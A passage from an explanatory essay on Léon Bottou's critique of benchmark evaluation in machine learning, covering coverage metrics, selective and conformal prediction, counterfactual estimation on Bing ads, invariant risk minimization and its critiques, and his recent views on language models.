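Rankings have also become less stable with language models. Hardt observes that the ImageNet models all learned from the same training data, while each language model learns from its own large and mostly unknown sample of the internet. A weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this using reinforcement learning without training data. Models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems before the preparation, and the rankings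 agreed much better afterwards.

Many language benchmarks also have more basic problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. The paper's example of a hidden bias is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with large ones.

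### Experiments that isolate one skill

Bottou's first suggestion was to design experiments for particular questions, as other scientists do. His example is the bAbI tasks, which his colleagues at Facebook had just published. Each task has very short computer-generated stories with questions that need one particular skill. In one story, Mary might pick up the milk in the kitchen and walk to the garden, and the program must combine these two facts to say where the milk is. Other tasks need three facts, or reasoning about space or time, so researchers can tell from a failure which skill is missing.

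The bAbI tasks improve the questions researchers ask, but they still assume that training and test data have the same distribution, since one generator produces both sets. A program might also learn patterns in the generator's output instead of the skill being tested. Invented tasks are now common. Bean and colleagues found them in 40.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

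### Getting authors to report limits

Bottou also said that papers rarely show where a method fails because authors fear that reviewers will use the failures against them, and he wanted reviewers to reward experiments that reveal failures. Since 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has asked authors to state in a checklist whether they discuss the limits of their work, and it tells reviewers not to punish honesty about those limits. Authors can satisfy this with a paragraph, without running the experiments Bottou wanted.

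Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that reviewers can do much more. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and its reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate conference track for papers that refute or criticise earlier ones, so that researchers get credit for finding the limits of other people's published methods.

### Coverage instead of average accuracy

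Bottou's most technical suggestion is to measure coverage, the share of inputs or kinds of input that a system can handle reliably. His example is a search engine whose queries follow Zipf's law, so a query's frequency is inversely proportional to its popularity rank.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are a million possible queries. The sum of 1/*r* over all ranks *r* is about 14.4, so the query with rank *r* makes up a fraction

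$$p_r = \frac{1}{14.4\,r}$$

of the traffic. Suppose also that the system learns a query once it can expect to have seen it ten times. With *n* examples, it learns every query with $n\,p_r \geq 10$, which means every rank up to *n*/144. With 1.44 million examples it learns 10,000 queries, and these make up about 68% of the traffic. With 2.88 million examples it learns 20,000 queries, but the share of traffic only rises to about 73%.

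The second 1.44 million examples barely raised average accuracy, but they doubled the number of queries the system had learned. The additional queries matter when traffic changes. If the 20,000 most popular queries all became equally common, the smaller system could answer half of them and the larger one all of them.

The calculation treats each query as a separate fact to learn, but real models also generalise from one query to similar ones. It also counts all queries equally, though a company that only cares about today's users might reasonably prefer to weight them by traffic. A system can benefit from high coverage only if it can tell which queries it has learned.

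Bottou lists three families of methods for this. In selective classification, the system has a classifier *h* and a rule *g* that decides whether to answer at all. Its coverage is the probability that it answers, and its selective risk is the probability of an error when it does:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{P}[g(x)=1], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{P}[h(x)\neq y \mid g(x)=1].$$

An engineer can usually lower the risk by making the rule answer less often. But the risk and the fraction of inputs answered are both averages over a distribution, so a rule that works on daytime photographs may give confident wrong answers on photographs taken at night.

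KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is more demanding because the learner must, for every input, either answer within a fixed margin of the truth or say "I don't know". With high probability, all its answers must be accurate, and it may decline only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, so it survives a shift in the inputs. But the designer has to assume that the true rule belongs to a known family. For rich families, the learner may have to decline an enormous number of times, and nobody knows a suitable family for "mousiness".

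Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works with almost any trained model. Instead of one label, the system returns a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. The engineer first takes some labelled photographs that the model hasn't seen and calculates how strange the correct label looks to the model on each. They then find a cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new photograph, the system returns every label whose score is under the cut-off. (Researchers in this area use "coverage" for the 90%, which is a different meaning from Bottou's.)

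The guarantee holds for any model, but only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the new photograph and the earlier ones would be equally probable in any order. The new one is then no more likely than the others to be strange. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a night-time photograph that follows a run of daytime ones is not exchangeable with them.

The 90% is also an average. If one photograph in twenty was taken at night, the system can get all of those wrong and still reach 90% by getting about 95% of the daytime ones right. To discover the problem, the engineer would have to label some night-time photographs and check them separately.

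## How Bottou's causal work took up the problem of biased data

The methods on Bottou's 2015 slides can help a system decide when not to answer, but they don't stop it from learning the wrong thing from a biased dataset. In 2019 Bottou and three colleagues proposed a training method meant to prevent this by looking for patterns that stay the same when the bias changes. Bottou had begun to work on causation before he gave the keynote in Lille, and he anticipated the problem there, but not this solution. His slides don't mention either of the method's two main ideas, which are to collect data under several different conditions and to look for what is invariant (unchanged) across them.

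### Counterfactual questions about advertising

The keynote slides refer to Bottou's earlier paper on Bing's advertising system once, for "a possible treatment of causal loops", in which a system shapes its own training data. In that paper, Bottou and colleagues wanted to use data they already had to answer counterfactual questions, such as how many clicks the system would have received last month if it had chosen ads differently. Bing could instead test a change on some of its users, but engineers had to build the change in full first, and each test typically took a couple of months.

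Their method works if the system adds a little randomness while it runs. On Bing, an ad needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the most prominent positions. For five weeks, on part of the traffic, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number *m*, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded 22 million pages. To estimate what a different choice of reserves would have done, they gave page number *i* the weight

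$$w_i = \frac{p^*(m_i)}{p(m_i)},$$

where *p* is the probability density they had used to draw *m*, and *p\** is the one they were asking about. If *p\** makes a certain multiplier twice as likely, pages with that multiplier count double. The weighted average of the clicks per page is the estimate.

The method works without knowing why users click. Because *m* was random, no hidden cause, such as a user's wish to buy something, could affect both *m* and the clicks. Bottou and colleagues checked the method by running reserves about 18% lower on another part of the traffic, and the measured results closely matched their estimates. The estimates became very uncertain for reserves far outside the range they had tried.

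This method corrects for a difference between two distributions, but only if engineers control the cause of the difference and have data from both. Someone who downloads a million photographs has neither that control nor that data. The paper comes closer to the 2019 method in a remark about mechanisms that stay the same over time. Bottou and colleagues used one such regularity and left the use of "arbitrary functional invariances" to future work. One of those colleagues, Jonas Peters, later developed invariant causal prediction with Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen. The 2019 method builds on that work, which they published in 2016.

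### Causal hints in a single dataset

Bottou took an intermediate step in the slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence Unsupervised Learning and Causation*, which are undated but cite an example from 2018. He returned to his complaints about average accuracy and about detecting phone calls, and pointed out that the algorithm is "statistically correct" even when it mislabels someone who is just standing next to a phone. In 2015 he had treated such problems as limits of the train/test method. Now he suggested that they might all arise because learning systems don't capture what causes what.

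Bottou and his colleagues looked for signs of causation in ordinary data. They generated artificial scatterplots in which one variable caused the other and trained a network to tell which was the cause. Given a plot of altitude against average temperature, for example, it should pick altitude. On a standard set of 100 real pairs of variables, the network was right 79% of the time.

They then applied the same network to features of photographs, to separate the features that are there because of an object from the ones that would be there anyway. Without a car in the picture, for example, its wheels would be missing too, but the road would still be there. In all 20 object categories they tried, the features that looked most like effects of the object were inside its outline more often than the features that looked most like its causes. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in a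 million, and the pattern disappeared when they used plain correlation instead of the network.

This is good evidence that a single dataset contains some causal information. But the method gets a fifth of simple pairs wrong and was trained only on artificial examples, so it is a weak basis for a reliable classifier. The 2019 method relies instead on how a pattern changes from one dataset to another.

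### Why shuffling the data loses information

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a program trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures in its training data show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The program learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on a picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The link between green and cows is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the collected data but that nobody expects to hold everywhere.

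The example closely resembles the car on a beach that Bottou used in 2015. Arjovsky and colleagues also cite Torralba and Efros on biased data, as Bottou did in his keynote, but they cite neither the keynote nor the advertising paper.

Arjovsky and colleagues go further than the keynote in criticizing the train/test method, because they object to mixing all the data before splitting it. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background, and 90% of those from another. The difference shows that the link between cows and green is unstable, and mixing the two collections discards this evidence. They write that "shuffling the data is something that we do", and that nature doesn't do it for us. Their example is MNIST, whose makers carefully mixed digits from different groups of writers. They cite a 1994 paper for MNIST that has Bottou as its first author.

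They propose to keep the data from each set of conditions separate and call each set an environment. The aim is a predictor *f* whose error is low even in the worst environment, including environments that nobody has collected data from:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", $R^e(f)$ is the expected risk in environment *e*, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments where the predictor might be used. This is close to the stronger contract that Bottou wanted from a system that recognises a concept.

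### What makes a predictor invariant

A small example from the paper has three quantities. The first, $X_1$, is a cause of *Y*, and $X_2$ is an effect of *Y*:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in *Y* is σ², which differs between environments. The noise in $X_2$ always has a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from both quantities is

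$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2.$$

In an environment with σ² = 10, the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.09 and 0.91, and with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. The formula relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$, and its weights change with the environment. If somebody sets $X_2$ to a million by hand, *Y* stays the same but the prediction becomes absurd. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in every environment. It is less accurate on the training data, but it still works when somebody interferes with $X_2$.

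Invariant causal prediction searches for a set of measured variables with this kind of stability. That makes little sense for photographs, where the measured variables are pixels and no single pixel causes anything to be a cow. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead learns a representation Φ, which turns the pixels into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. Together they are an invariant predictor if the same *w* is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

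$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum is the total risk across the training environments when *w* is applied to the output of Φ. The condition on the right means that no other classifier $\bar{w}$ using the same features would have a lower risk in any of these environments. A feature that measures how green the picture is fails this condition, because the probability that a green picture shows a cow differs from country to country.

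This problem is very hard to solve exactly, since every condition contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Now Φ is the whole predictor and outputs a score, and *w* is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the risk in an environment would change if *w* moved slightly away from 1. When it is zero, making all scores a little more or less confident would not help. The number λ determines how heavily the gradient is penalized. With λ = 0, the method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimises the average error on the pooled data.

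### The experiment with coloured digits

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues made a version of MNIST called Colored MNIST, in which they knew which pattern was spurious. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A program that relies on shape alone, and recognises every shape perfectly, is therefore right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

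Colour is a better clue than shape during training, and a program that uses only colour gets 85% right on average there, but 10% in the test environment. The IRMv1 penalty can detect the problem because colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. A program that relies on colour should therefore be more confident in one training environment than in the other, so no single set of scores suits both.

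| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM did much worse than guessing in the test environment. IRM came within about six points of a network given images without colour, though nothing in IRM's training identified colour as the problem.

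Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all the others. The proof needs more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, where *d* is the number of input measurements and *r* is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 measurements and 10 features, that means more than 100 environments. They must also differ enough from one another, so random pieces of one large dataset don't count. Arjovsky and colleagues called the result pessimistic, since two environments had been enough for the coloured digits. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

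### Did IRM beat ordinary training?

The result on coloured digits is less impressive given how Arjovsky and colleagues chose the training settings, such as λ. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky's team tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings, IRM still did clearly better on the original problem. But if they had chosen a network using only the training environments, it would have done worse in the test environment than a predictor that always outputs zero.

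Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, ran a much larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several environments, and they held out one at a time for testing. When they used data from the training environments to choose the settings, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however they chose the settings.

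Their results on coloured digits show how much this choice matters. When settings were chosen on the training environments, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When settings were chosen on the held-out environment, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%, so IRM could find the right pattern, but only with data that a real user wouldn't have. These scores are averages over all three environments, each held out in turn, so they are not comparable with the ones in the table.

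The comparison damages the idea of invariance less than it damages IRM as a practical tool. In six of the seven collections, the environments change how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label, so most of the test didn't involve the problem IRM was designed for. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well on many ordinary tasks. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, who conclude that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is often stable. The students expect invariance to be more useful when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a program predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

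### Can IRM find the right pattern in theory?

Kamath and colleagues also found a flaw in IRMv1 that more data would not fix. They reduced the coloured digits to two signals, shape and colour, and made shape more reliable. Shape was wrong 10% of the time everywhere, while colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test. The full version of IRM ignores colour here and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ERM. IRMv1 with a very large λ does worst, with a loss of 0.38.

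IRMv1 fails here because it only checks whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would lower the loss. A predictor can pass this check and still use colour. In this example, such a predictor has a lower training loss than the one that uses only shape, and adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, though, and differ only in how confident they are. With real neural networks on the digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, not worse. Kamath and colleagues credit Bottou with part of the analysis that explains the failure.

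Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) also studied the full objective, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assumed that some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, such as the background, varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the varying features passes the invariance test and has a lower training loss than the right one. This requirement is weaker than the one in the original theorem, but it is still hard to meet for photographs, which have a huge number of varying features.

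Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is more serious. They constructed a predictor that does not use the background in nearly all the training pictures but does use it whenever a picture is far from anything in training. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny, so the penalty hardly separates it from a truly invariant predictor. In a different enough environment, it behaves like a predictor trained with ERM, and if the link between background and label is reversed there, it can be wrong almost every time. Ruling this out would require training environments that cover nearly all the possibilities, and then ERM would probably work too. They proved that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

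In a note on his web page for *Invariant Risk Minimization*, last edited in April 2022, Bottou wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem" but that "it is too early to give up". He linked the first remark to a 2021 paper and the second to one from 2022. That seems a fair judgement of the evidence up to then. IRM showed that differences between datasets contain information that ordinary training doesn't use, but nobody had shown that the method could use this information reliably on realistic problems.

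### Fiction machines

Bottou's recent public writing is mostly about language models. On the *More news* page of his website, Bottou (2026) describes two pieces he wrote with the causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf. "Borges and AI", from 2023, uses the stories of Jorge Luis Borges to explain what language models do. "The Fiction Machine", in *SIAM News*, summarises that argument and adds points about what they call "the curse of alignment". In his summary of the second piece, Bottou describes language models as machines that write internally coherent stories that may have nothing to do with the facts. He complains that people work hard to align these machines with their expectations and remove "hallucinations", while ignoring that the ability to make up stories is key to intelligence.

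Bottou's defence of made-up stories continues his causal work. He argues that to understand a historical battle, we must be able to imagine how it would have gone if the circumstances or decisions had been different. He and his colleagues asked the same kind of question about Bing's ads.

It fits less well with the engineering argument Bottou made in Lille in 2015, when he asked for components with stronger contracts. A programmer who builds a language model into a larger program usually needs its statements to be true, and an invented fact can break the program just as a mislabelled picture can. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can be good at inventing stories and still be a poor source of facts. But his recent posts cover what such machines are and how people perceive them, with little on how to build dependable software with them.

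In February 2026 Bottou announced that he had left Facebook AI Research after eleven years for the Flatiron Institute, a Simons Foundation research centre that develops computational methods for mathematics and the sciences. He said he had come to see understanding AI as "more important than just building it". He argued that people can't say precisely how intelligence works, but they know much more about how these machines work than about their own thinking, so they can use the machines as models. He also wants to observe how AI changes the methods of the empirical sciences, whose experiments he had held up as an example to his own field in 2015.
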